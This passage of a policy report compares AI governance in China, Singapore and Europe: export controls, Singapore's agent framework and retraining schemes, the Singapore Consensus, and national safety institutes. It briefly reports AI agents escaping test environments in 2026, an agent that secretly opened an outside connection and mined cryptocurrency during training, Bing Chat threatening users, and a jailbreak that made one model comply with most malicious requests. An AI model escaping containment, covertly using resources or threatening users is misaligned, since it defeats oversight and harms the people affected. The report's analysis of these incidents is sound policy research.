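Officials have become more cautious as the models have improved. Xi endorsed both openness and control in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The commerce ministry had been talking since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limits on foreign access. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

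The government chose one of the lighter options. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also introduced a registration requirement that took effect the same day. Before transferring a listed technology abroad or licensing it for use there, a company must register the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The requirement also applies when a foreign owner takes control of the technology.

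Two AI items on the list are directly relevant to preparedness. The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. A commerce ministry spokesperson said such tools could help attackers reach critical infrastructure and that AI must remain under human control, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

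The treatment of open models is hard to reconcile with that purpose. The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and new open-source releases would get automatic permission almost as soon as a company applied. Publishing weights is irreversible, yet it would face less scrutiny than a licence to a single foreign customer. The ban on malicious-code technology should still apply, but officials will have to decide whether it covers a general-purpose model that can write effective malware.

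*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with state television, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. The account said the controls would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or online connection. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is not closing off its open models but is making clear that it can. Beijing could withhold future models, but not those already published.

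### Does China act faster?

China was quick to regulate chatbots. The CAC published draft rules less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the final measures took effect at eight and a half months, on 15 August 2023. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, and Canada's bill failed after two and a half years. The export rules also came quickly, with a binding duty to register about four months after the first reported talks.

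Legislation has been much slower. The State Council put a general AI law on its work plan in 2023. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China intended to speed up AI legislation, and an NDRC official made a similar promise at a briefing in November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which covered the briefing, reported that the country still had no national law devoted to AI. At least three groups of scholars have written model laws in the meantime.

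The comparison also depends on which rules are compared. California has required large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks since January 2026, and the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to frontier models since August. China has no equivalent of either rule. Democracies can also move quickly when they use executive powers. Donald Trump issued an order on frontier models two months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

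China's advantage is that its ministries can impose binding rules at short notice once the leadership agrees on a problem. Companies have little opportunity to challenge those rules in court, and officials can soften or tighten enforcement without changing the text. This freedom also lets them make large mistakes quickly. In July 2021 the government banned profit-making tutoring in core school subjects, and a large industry collapsed within months. The quality of a rapid decision about AI would depend on the information officials had when they made it.

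### Are the rules mainly about political control?

The evidence on the registration system mostly supports this claim. A provider's duties depend on whether its service can influence opinion, regardless of how capable the model is, and the first group of required tests concerns loyalty to official values. The models reflect these priorities. In September 2025 the American government's testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as American models did. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre has a duty to promote American AI, so its choice of tests deserves some scepticism, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

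The claim fits the rest of the rules less well. Labels help people recognise fake videos, which protects the party's image but also protects people from fraud. The restrictions on AI companions protect children, and the standard's tests cover discrimination and privacy, which are also concerns in Europe. The proposed export ban deals with cyberattacks. In July 2025 AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* recorded Premier Li's call for AI to remain under human control, and official documents have since repeated that aim often enough to influence what ministries do.

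Political control and public safety can also conflict. A government that screens every public model has the staff, legal powers and contacts to screen for other dangers. But companies have limited time for compliance, and they will spend it on the tests that decide whether they can launch. Engineers who see a serious fault may keep quiet if they expect officials to treat a public warning as disloyalty.

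### What outsiders cannot observe

Foreigners can read most of the rules but see little of how officials apply them. The CAC publishes lists of registered services but not test results or its reasons for rejecting applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether its officials also ask privately about cyber or biological risks. Budgets and staff numbers for safety testing are equally hard to find, as are accounts of any emergency exercise based on an escaped AI agent.

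China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart cities, according to its market regulator (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). The figure shows ambition and organisation, but not how many companies follow the standards or whether a proposed international guide to generative AI risks will survive negotiation.

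Tran found that public English-language evidence on how China carries out and corrects its AI policies is uneven, and warned that missing evidence leaves open whether China has a given capacity. Missing evidence about accidents also leaves questions open. Western companies disclosed several AI escapes in 2026, but a lack of similar announcements from Chinese companies would not mean that their agents had stayed contained. One Chinese case is public because researchers linked to Alibaba described it in a technical paper. During training, their agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside server and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency.

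Foreign access to Chinese models looks unlikely to improve soon. Chatham House judges that Beijing cannot accept international checks that would let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training. Foreign governments can test open models themselves, but for closed models, or those a company keeps for internal use, they depend on what the company or the Chinese state decides to tell them.

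## Singapore: guidance, testing tools and retraining in a small state

Singapore has no leading frontier developer and no general AI law, yet advisers in other countries often recommend it as an example to follow. They usually cite its practical guidance for companies, its free tools for testing AI products, and SkillsFuture, a national retraining system that began in 2015. The World Bank uses Singapore as a case study, and the country ranks high in several AI indices. Most of this praise is for adopting AI well. The government has little power over the foreign developers whose models Singaporean companies use, and its AI strategy contains no emergency plan.

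### A strategy built around adoption

In February 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a National AI Council, which he chairs. He promised that the agencies for research, regulation and investment would "pull in the same direction" (TechNode Global, 2026). On 20 May the government updated its National AI Strategy of December 2023. The update centres on four "missions", in advanced manufacturing, finance, healthcare and connectivity (mainly ports, aviation and transport). These sectors produced about 40% of GDP in 2025. For each one, officials plan to set problems specific enough to attract leading AI companies to Singapore to solve them. The finance missions, announced in November, cover financial crime, access to financing and safe transactions by AI agents (Low, 2026).

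Singapore has chosen not to compete at the frontier. A government-commissioned economic review recommended in June that it become a hub for developing and using AI solutions instead of building the largest models or data centres, according to Xinhua's *Singapore targets global leadership in AI solutions* (2026). Land and electricity are scarce, and public research computing is modest. The national supercomputer ASPIRE 2A+ has 320 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the machine would need about two and a half years to train a model that reaches the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

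The share of small and medium-sized businesses using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024, and the share of larger ones rose from 44% to 62.5%. These figures do not measure how much the businesses gained. In The Straits Times' *Singapore has an AI strategy, but does it have a deployment plan?* (2026), Tan Chong Huat and Tan Poh Hwee argue that pilot projects show effort but not economic value. The update includes some measured results, such as a Land Transport Authority tool that cut the time needed to report on a system's vulnerabilities from two weeks to a day. But the update does not discuss loss of control or name anyone to lead the response to an AI emergency.

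### What a company does with the guidance

Singapore prefers to try voluntary guidance before it legislates. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and one for generative AI in 2024. In January 2026 it added a framework for AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Officials hope to learn which requirements are practical before they write a law. In the May update, they committed to assessing whether Singapore needs a general AI law.

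Suppose an insurer wants an AI agent to read travel claims, check the policy and pay customers. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises the framework's four parts, which the insurer might apply as follows.

1. It assesses and limits the risks in advance. The agent can pay up to S$500 and can read medical records but not change them.
2. It makes people accountable. A named manager answers for the system, and staff must approve larger payments and all refusals.
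3. It adds technical controls. Engineers test the agent, release it to a few customers first, record its actions and keep a way to stop it.
4. It helps users act responsibly. Customers learn that they are dealing with an agent and how to reach a person, and employees learn the agent's common mistakes.

The insurer can then test its systems with AI Verify, a set of tools the government introduced in 2022. The original toolkit is for conventional models, such as one that scores claims for possible fraud. Its software measures robustness, how far staff can explain a result, and fairness, for example by comparing error rates between age groups. The insurer also completes a checklist about its procedures and has to supply evidence of them. The toolkit produces a report without a pass or fail grade.

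For the agent, which runs on a language model, the insurer would use a newer guide, the Starter Kit, and Project Moonshot, a free program that combines benchmarks with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The insurer could also have an independent firm test the agent through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026 the sandbox had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors. The government plans to help 10,000 businesses adopt AI over three years, so few of them will get outside testing unless the sandbox becomes far larger.

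Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Sector regulators add some pressure. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, for example, consulted on AI risk guidelines for financial companies in 2025. A bank that ignores such guidelines commits no offence, but the authority can judge its risk management less favourably as a result.

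These tools test products more than the underlying models. The insurer would learn whether its agent leaks medical records, but not whether the model it runs on could help someone design a pathogen. The advice to limit an agent's access would have been relevant to the summer's escapes, but those began in foreign laboratories, where Singapore's guidance does not apply.

Singapore also has an AI safety institute, based at Nanyang Technological University. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its South Korean counterpart tested whether agents could finish routine work without leaking data. The institute also organised a red-teaming challenge in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries found that AI applications protected data inconsistently and had inadequate safeguards in several languages. This testing is useful, and English-speaking testers could easily neglect it. But Singapore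 has not announced regular access to unreleased frontier models, so it depends on developers and foreign institutes for early warning.

### Where Singapore has binding rules

Parliament has legislated on particular harms and sectors, often through laws that also cover other technologies.

| Area | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Elections | A 2024 law bans realistic fake content that shows candidates saying or doing things they did not, during the election period |
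| Online abuse | A 2025 law created a commission that can order action against harms including deepfake abuse |
| Personal data | Organisations need consent or another legal ground to use personal data, including for AI |
| Critical infrastructure | Owners must report serious cyber incidents within two hours of learning of them |
| Medical devices | Companies must register AI diagnostic software before selling it |
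| Driverless vehicles | Companies need permission for trials on public roads |

The infrastructure rule matters most in an emergency, such as an escaped AI agent breaking into a power company. The company would have to alert the Cyber Security Agency much sooner than the British bill would require. Under the Cybersecurity Act, a minister can also order people and organisations to take emergency measures against a serious and imminent threat to essential services. A foreign laboratory that lost control of an agent would have no duty to tell Singapore, so the first warning might come from the victim.

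### SkillsFuture and help for mid-career workers

SkillsFuture reduces the cost of training for almost everyone and gives extra help to people aged 40 and over, whose qualifications are more likely to be out of date. The Ministry of Education's *Career Impact of SkillsFuture Credits, Mid-Career Training Allowance and Level-Up Programme* (2025) lists the amounts. Citizens receive S$500 in training credit at 25, and the state pays up to 70% of the fees for approved courses. From 40, they get another S$4,000 in credit and subsidies of up to 90%. Those who take long full-time courses can also receive half their previous average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for at most 24 months over their lifetime.

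A 45-year-old bookkeeper earning S$5,000 a month could take a full-time course that costs S$20,000. A 90% subsidy would leave S$2,000, which the credit would cover, and the bookkeeper would receive S$2,500 a month. A manager who had earned S$8,000 a month would receive S$3,000, or 38% of the old salary. Both would have to live on half their income or less, which helps explain why far more people take short courses.

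SkillsFuture Singapore supported training for 606,000 people in 2025, according to its *More Than 1 in 2 Eligible Singaporeans Aged 30-75 Utilised SkillsFuture Credit* (2026). Only 5,300 received the training allowance, though it was new that year. Demand for training rose because an earlier credit was due to expire in December, and some people probably chose a course just to use the credit in time. In the first year of the S$4,000 credit, about 36,000 people claimed S$24 million, or roughly S$670 each.

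A government scheme that started in April 2025 also gives people who lose their jobs involuntarily up to S$6,000 over six months while they look for work (Singapore government, 2025). That averages at most S$1,000 a month, which would not support a family for long.

Other programmes pay the employer. Under place-and-train conversion, a company hires someone from another field and trains them on the job. The state covers up to 70% of the salary during training, or 90% for people over 40 and the long-term unemployed, within monthly limits. Companies can also get grants to redesign jobs, and a S$150 million programme offers them cloud credits, AI tools and advice. The National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the country's union federation, runs more than 3,800 committees in which employers and workers plan training and new technology together. In October 2026 the government added three initiatives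 to help companies of all sizes adopt AI, as Subhani (2026) reported in *Singapore unveils new initiatives to help companies harness AI*.

### What the evaluations found

Singapore has better evidence on retraining than most countries. The strongest is *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme*, a study by two Ministry of Manpower economists in the Economic Survey of Singapore. They matched about 17,900 people placed between 2017 and 2022 with similar workers who had not taken part, using age, past wages, sector and other traits. They then subtracted the matched group's wage growth from the participants', so that a general rise in pay would not count as an effect of the programme.

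Older participants gained more than younger ones over the four years after placement, 8.8% against 5.7%. These figures may overstate the programme's effect, because employers chose whom to hire and may have picked people with drive or talent that the records did not show. The economists also excluded anyone with less than three months of employment records at the new company, which left out the placements that failed soonest.

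The table combines this study with official placement figures and two other controlled studies, both published in the Economic Survey of Singapore. The 2024 study examined post-diploma courses for mid-career workers, and the 2018 study examined vocational training.

| Programme | Result | Control group? |
|---|---|---|
| Place-and-train conversion | Wages 2.5% higher in the first year and 5.8–6.5% higher in the next four; job retention 3.9 percentage points higher | Yes |
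| Post-diploma courses | Real monthly wages 4.6–10.8% higher | Yes |
| Full vocational qualifications | Real wages 5.8% higher in the following year | Yes |
| Short vocational modules | Real wages 0.8% higher in the following year | Yes |
| Career transition courses | 51% of 15,000 people in new roles within six months | No |
| Computing and communications courses among these | 44% of 8,000 people in new roles within six months | No |

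The last two rows are weak evidence of what the courses achieved, since some trainees would have found work anyway. *Outcomes and Effectiveness of AI-Related SkillsFuture Programmes* (Ministry of Education, 2026) adds that officials did not track the wages of the computing trainees and generally do not track whether short courses lead to jobs. The Institute for Adult Learning (2025), a Singaporean research body, found that structured training alone brings no significant wage return. The table is consistent with that finding, since the larger gains follow a substantial qualification or a job that came with the training, rather than the short courses that most people take.

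Training also benefits employers. According to the Economic Survey of Singapore (2021), a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of local staff whom a company sponsored for training raised its labour productivity by 2.2% on average over two years.

### Slow job loss and fast job loss

Singapore designed these schemes for an economy in which some occupations shrink while others grow. Workers get months to retrain, on the assumption that an employer will have a job for them afterwards. Singapore has roughly 2.4 million resident workers. If AI eliminated 1% of their jobs in a year, 24,000 people would need new work, which is more than the total number of place-and-train conversions the evaluation counted over six years. Companies would also be less willing to hire and train newcomers while they were cutting staff.

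In its 2025 Budget speech, Singapore's government acknowledged that AI's effects on particular jobs were hard to predict and offered more lifelong learning in response. But officials who pay for a year of training have to guess which jobs will exist when it ends, and AI is already taking over tasks in technology and finance. In October 2026 the government extended mid-career support to 140 more programmes, for people moving into those two fields and maritime work, according to CNA's *SkillsFuture mid-career support to cover 140 more training programmes* (2026).

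The job market showed signs of strain that month. The NTUC's leader, Ng Chee Meng, warned that gaps were opening in the workforce even as the economy grew, and that graduates were taking longer to find jobs, according to *New structural gaps are appearing in the workforce* (Ng, 2026). CNA's *Retrenched in their 50s* (2026) reported that older workers were also taking longer to recover from layoffs. These reports do not establish that AI was the cause. Whatever the cause, new graduates get less support for retraining, because the largest credits and the training allowance go mainly to people over 40.

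In 2026 the government merged its training and employment agencies into the Skills and Workforce Development Agency, so one agency can now see whether a course led to a job. The two functions had been split since 2016, according to Civil Service College's *The Evolving SkillsFuture Movement*. In September the new agency launched more than 200 AI courses with six months of free access to premium AI tools, as Tan (2026) reported in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026) reports that about seven in ten conversion participants earned more than in their last job.

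Singapore can pay out money quickly in a crisis. In spring 2020 it paid three-quarters of the first S$4,600 of local employees' monthly wages to prevent layoffs. That worked because most of those jobs would be needed again after the pandemic. If AI made a job unnecessary, the same subsidy would only delay the layoff.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has more influence abroad as a host than as a regulator. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 AI researchers and officials from 11 countries, and in May it published the result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several governments' safety institutes. A committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio and two Tsinghua professors, wrote a draft and revised it after comments from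 the others. The document sorts technical safety research into three areas:

1. Risk assessment covers ways to measure what a model can do and how much harm it might cause, including secure methods for outsiders to test a model without being able to steal it.
2. Development covers ways to specify how a system should behave, build it to do so and verify the result.
3. Control covers ways to monitor systems after release and intervene when they go wrong.

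The participants looked for research that competitors would gain from sharing, and compared it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. If American and Chinese laboratories agreed on how to test whether a model can escape its test environment, neither side would lose much commercially, and both would be safer from the other's accidents.

Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, none of which appeared in the 2025 list, contributed alongside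 staff of the main American developers.

The 2026 report also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them. Research cannot provide either. The 2025 document excluded policy, and its contributors spoke only for themselves. Yang objects in *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore's Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* that technical safety is hard to separate from politics, because cultures and governments differ over what counts as "safe" or a "risk". The criticism is fair, but the narrow scope probably made agreement possible. American and Chinese researchers can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on which government should be allowed to use it.

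Being a meeting place also serves Singapore's own interests, because it depends on both the United States and China. Its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages draw on work with Google and Alibaba. Amazon's cloud division plans to invest S$23.5 billion in its Singapore operations by 2028, and Singapore's advanced chips come from American companies. An American rule of January 2025 would have capped Singapore's purchases of these chips, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May. If Washington or Beijing demanded that its partners choose a side, Singapore could lose suppliers as well as participants in the meetings it hosts.

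### What other countries could copy

The guidance is the easiest part for other countries to copy. Singapore publishes it free on a website with more than 30 digital and AI resources, and a ministry with a handful of specialists could adapt the agent framework in a few weeks. The testing tools are also free, and are especially useful to countries whose languages the large developers neglect, provided that someone there can interpret the results.

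Training credits are harder to copy. In 2017 a criminal syndicate used false claims to take nearly S$40 million from SkillsFuture, despite Singapore's capable civil service. Britain had closed a similar scheme in 2001 because of fraud, little more than a year after launching it. A government that copies the credits needs staff to approve courses and check claims. To learn whether the courses work, it needs data like the wage and employment records that Singapore's economists used, which cover all resident employees.

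Prabhakar and colleagues point out that the same policy can be easier to carry out in one place than another. Singapore has about six million people and no provincial governments. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025. When its ministers publish voluntary guidance, companies know that a law could follow within months. Companies would take the same guidance less seriously in a country like Canada, whose AI bill never passed. Cooperation on retraining also depends on close ties between the governing party and the NTUC, whose leader is a former minister.

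Much of the public evidence on SkillsFuture exists because members of parliament, including the opposition, asked for it. In reply to a question from a member of the governing party, the government admitted that officials had not tracked the wages of computing trainees. Long one-party rule can still make it harder for outsiders to expose failures.

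## How policy advice uses national examples

Advisers who tell a government to copy Singapore's training credits or Britain's safety institute are recommending policy transfer, in which one country adopts an institution or rule first tried in another. A good example can save years of trial and error, but the lesson depends on which countries the adviser looked at and why. Some advisers rely on well-known cases. Others look for countries that resemble their own, or use statistics to find countries that do better than expected.

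### Well-known cases

Famous examples are persuasive because readers already know how they ended. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use two of them, tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, to answer politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited the need for such evidence when he vetoed a bill on frontier models in 2024. In the tobacco and climate debates, companies that stood to lose from regulation also asked for more research, and regulation came long after it was needed.

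The parallels with tobacco and fossil fuels show that an industry can use calls for evidence to delay regulation, but not how often such calls are mistaken. People remember these two cases because those who doubted the harm were wrong. An adviser who starts from famous failures will miss the forgotten cases in which a feared harm never appeared and waiting spared a country a bad law.

Casper and colleagues have a better argument that does not depend on history. Officials who wait for evidence about AI risks may be waiting for something that nobody has a reason to publish. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. The paper therefore recommends that governments begin with rules that produce that evidence.

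It then checks seven jurisdictions (Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) against 15 such policy goals and concludes that all of them could do much more. The conclusion follows, but a checklist mostly records whether a rule exists, so a country could improve its result by passing a reporting duty that nobody enforces. None of the seven is a low-income country, so the comparison offers little guidance to a government with a handful of specialists.

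### Countries that beat a prediction

A statistical test can find lesser-known examples. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank working paper, looks for countries that are readier for AI than their economies would suggest. A list of the highest-scoring countries would include only rich ones, from which a poor country may have little to learn.

The study starts with the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index for 2023, which runs from 0 to 1 and, despite its name, measures readiness to adopt AI. It compares each country's score with its economic complexity, meaning the variety and sophistication of its exports and scientific research. Mandon combined the export and research measures into one number, also between 0 and 1, and then fitted a straight line:

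predicted readiness = α + β × economic complexity

α and β minimize the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, with each country weighted by population. The published predictions imply a line of about 0.295 + 0.508 × complexity for high-income countries, while poorer countries have their own lines. Singapore's complexity is 0.718, so its predicted score is 0.660. Its actual score was 0.801, the highest of all. Across the 125 countries in the full sample, complexity accounts for 70% of the variation in readiness.

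A country counts as an "overperformer" if it beats its prediction and also scores above a cutoff close to the average for its income group. The cutoff is 0.7 for high-income countries, 0.5 for upper-middle-income ones and 0.4 for the rest. Twenty-four countries passed:

- **High income:** Australia, Denmark, Finland, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore and South Korea.
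- **Upper-middle income:** Albania, China, Costa Rica, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Ukraine.
- **Lower-middle and low income:** Ghana, India, Morocco, Rwanda, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Vietnam.

| Country | Actual score | Predicted score | Gap | Overperformer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 0.552 | 0.392 | +0.160 | Yes |
| Singapore | 0.801 | 0.660 | +0.141 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.628 | 0.500 | +0.128 | No, below the cutoff |
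| China | 0.635 | 0.533 | +0.102 | Yes |
| Rwanda | 0.437 | 0.388 | +0.049 | Yes |
| Canada | 0.713 | 0.740 | −0.027 | No |
| United States | 0.771 | 0.803 | −0.032 | No |
| France | 0.698 | 0.733 | −0.035 | No |
| United Kingdom | 0.731 | 0.792 | −0.061 | No |

An appendix to the study labels China, India and Malaysia as failing the test and Brazil, Kenya and Lebanon as passing it. These labels contradict both the main text and the scores printed beside them. The cutoff also oddly excludes the United Arab Emirates, which scored 0.128 above its prediction, but includes the Netherlands, which scored only 0.019 above its own.

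Mandon's explanations for Singapore's place on the list include its governance framework, the AI Verify testing toolkit, fast networks and training programmes. Rwanda, the only low-income country on the list, has an office for responsible AI and a national policy that requires its utilities regulator to review ethical guidelines every year. It also collects taxes effectively, works well with donors and has a centralised government that can push through reforms. In 2024 Rwanda and Singapore published an AI playbook for small states.

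The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Mandon's own summary of the study, advises governments to start with governance rather than infrastructure, on the grounds that regulation and ethics is the top driver of overperformance everywhere. The study's figures do not support that claim. Among the upper-middle-income overperformers, digital infrastructure makes up 28.8% of the average score, and regulation and ethics 24.5%. These percentages also describe the makeup of the whole score, so they do not explain why a country scored higher than predicted.

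The title's claim about policy choice is also doubtful. Policy is only one of the factors outside the model that contribute to the gap between a country's actual and predicted scores. Kazakhstan mainly exports oil, gas and minerals, and ranks 121st of 130 countries for research complexity, so the model predicts a low score. But oil revenue can pay for networks and universities. Norway and Australia also earn much of their income from raw materials. For such countries, a large gap may mean that complexity is a poor measure of their resources.

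Mandon also tested 67 historical, political and economic variables to see which best predicted the index. The two most reliable were life expectancy in 1960 and how long the economy had been open to trade. Governments cannot change either of these, and the line used to identify overperformers does not adjust for them. Mandon reports that the overperformers scored significantly above their predictions, but this is close to circular, because the study selected them for being above the line.

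A high score on the index, even a well-earned one, does not show that a country has achieved good outcomes. The index combines conditions that should help a country use AI, such as internet access, science education and adaptable laws, but it does not measure whether hospitals treated patients better or whether officials handled a serious failure. Among the six countries in the earlier sections, Britain scores furthest below its prediction, yet it has the most experienced government testers. Much of the evidence in the case studies also comes from national strategies, which describe intentions. For example, the study's source for Ghana's responsible AI office is the strategy that proposed it. Singapore's controlled wage studies are better evidence of success.

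The World Bank summary is more convincing on what other countries can copy. It describes three ways of organising AI policy. In Singapore and Rwanda, the state leads. In Malaysia and Kazakhstan, the government sets the conditions and companies do most of the work, with Malaysian employers paying a levy that funds training. In India, ministries, state governments and companies act semi-independently within broad national plans. The summary warns that none of these approaches can simply be copied. Singapore's, for example, rests on decades of trust between government and industry. It recommends that governments study countries with similar resources instead of the top-ranked ones. That is good advice, even though the statistical test cannot prove which of a similar country's policies worked.

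### Britain, America and China as examples for Europe

Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a plan published by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They compare Europe with Britain because Britain faces a similar problem, and with the United States and China because they have resources Europe lacks. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

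The plan draws on about 300 English-language sources. It assesses whether European governments understand frontier AI, whether Europe has assets that give it bargaining power, and whether its strategies are coherent and well funded. It finds Europe unprepared on all three.

| Measure | Europe | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget of the main expert body | €46 million (EU AI Office) | About €113 million (British institute) |
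| Distance behind the best models | 6–12 months | 3–6 months (China) |
| Share of known AI supercomputing power | 5% | 75% (United States), 14% (China) |
| Share of leading AI researchers working there, 2022 | 8% (continental Europe) | 12% (China); a majority in the United States |
| Industrial electricity prices, 2023 | 158% higher than in the United States | — |

The supercomputing figures are rough because they come from a dataset that covers only 10–20% of such machines. The gap in models may matter more than it seems, because the 2026 rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test took only eight months, which is within the range of Europe's estimated lag.

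The plan uses Britain as its model for building expertise. The British institute was exempt from many civil service rules on hiring and pay, and assembled a team of leading researchers within three months. One of its teams studies where AI is heading and briefs senior officials. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people across the institute and its parent department work on AI policy or track AI progress. The EU AI Office has stronger legal powers, but it hires more slowly and has no national security mandate.

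The plan uses the United States as both a standard and a warning. American companies are planning data centres on a scale that Europe cannot match, and the US government has shown that it may restrict even its allies' access. A Biden administration rule, since withdrawn, would have limited chip sales to 18 EU member states. The plan draws on China's example of coordinated planning, in which the state builds data centres close to large power supplies, but does not tell Europe to adopt Chinese methods. It also leaves open whether Europe should build frontier models at all.

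Europe has some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and foreign developers want access to about 440 million European consumers. However, ASML depends on American technology, and if Europe threatened to withhold the machines, the United States, which Europe relies on for security, could retaliate.

The plan's main recommendation is that the president of the European Commission order a further report on AGI preparedness, to be finished within about six months. Its lead author would need technical credibility and high political standing, and would work with a small team of experts on competitive pay. The report would cover how to gain from AGI without becoming dependent on others, how to prepare institutions and society for rapid change, and how to strengthen international stability. National leaders would then discuss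 it at a dedicated meeting of the European Council.

The British comparison supports the finding that Europe needs more expertise. Britain is also a rich democracy that relies mostly on foreign frontier models, and its institute started with more than twice the AI Office's budget while serving far fewer people. Negele and colleagues are less convincing when they say this expertise arguably enabled Britain to host the first AI summit, test American models and secure a £31 billion technology deal. Britain also had Google DeepMind's headquarters and close intelligence ties with the United States, advantages the EU could still lack if it copied the institute's hiring rules.

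Comparisons with the United States and China measure industrial strength more than preparedness. If Europe doubled its share of computing power, it could run more AI under its own control. But its officials would not automatically learn sooner what an American model could do, or know how to respond if an AI agent escaped.

Whether Europe needs another report depends on the decision. Further analysis makes sense before governments spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres that might become obsolete. It is less useful for addressing the shortage of experts. Negele and colleagues write that closing this gap depends more on political will than on the supply of talent, so the Commission could change its hiring rules straight away.

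The plan's template is another famous example, the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. The report set the terms of the EU's economic debate, but a year later the EU had fully implemented 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11%. The plan acknowledges this and argues that the report still changed what leaders felt obliged to discuss. That is a real achievement, but a weak precedent for a problem the plan considers urgent. If the Commission had ordered the new report in December 2025, it would have arrived around June 2026, shortly before AI agents began escaping from test environments. At the Draghi report's rate of implementation, few of the new report's recommendations would have been in force by the end of 2026.

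### How the safety institute spread

Countries have copied the British institute more than any other example in this field. Within 15 months of its launch, at least six other countries had founded or designated a similar body. The EU's AI Office belongs to the same international network as the British institute.

| Body and present name | Start | Staff or budget | Access to frontier models | Legal power over developers |
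|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Over 100 technical experts; £100 million at first, £120 million more in 2026 | Often before release, by agreement | None |
| United States: Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Announced November 2023 | Up to $10 million in 2024 | Before and after release, by agreement | None |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | A few dozen staff in 2025 | With developers' consent | None |
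| European Union: AI Office | 2024 | €46 million at first; over 100 experts | Can demand access since August 2026 | Can order changes or a recall, and fine developers |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | S$50 million for the research centre that became the institute | No regular early access announced | None |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years; C$50 million more in 2026 | No promise of early access from developers | None |
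| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | About 30 staff planned at launch | With developers' consent | None of its own; a ministry enforces the country's AI law |
| France: INESIA | January 2025 | €36 million planned, none committed by mid-2025 | No early access planned | None; the EU AI Office has the powers |

The budgets are not strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and some bodies borrow staff from their parent organisations. The last column shows that seven of the eight bodies have no legal power of their own to make a developer do anything. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept its voluntary approach even after the summer's escapes.

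### What the international network has done

The institutes formed a network in November 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: the eight in the table plus Australia and Kenya. Just before the first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, suggested priorities including standards and information sharing. They particularly wanted members to agree on what a company's safety framework should contain, because many developers had promised to publish one but there was little agreement on what that meant.

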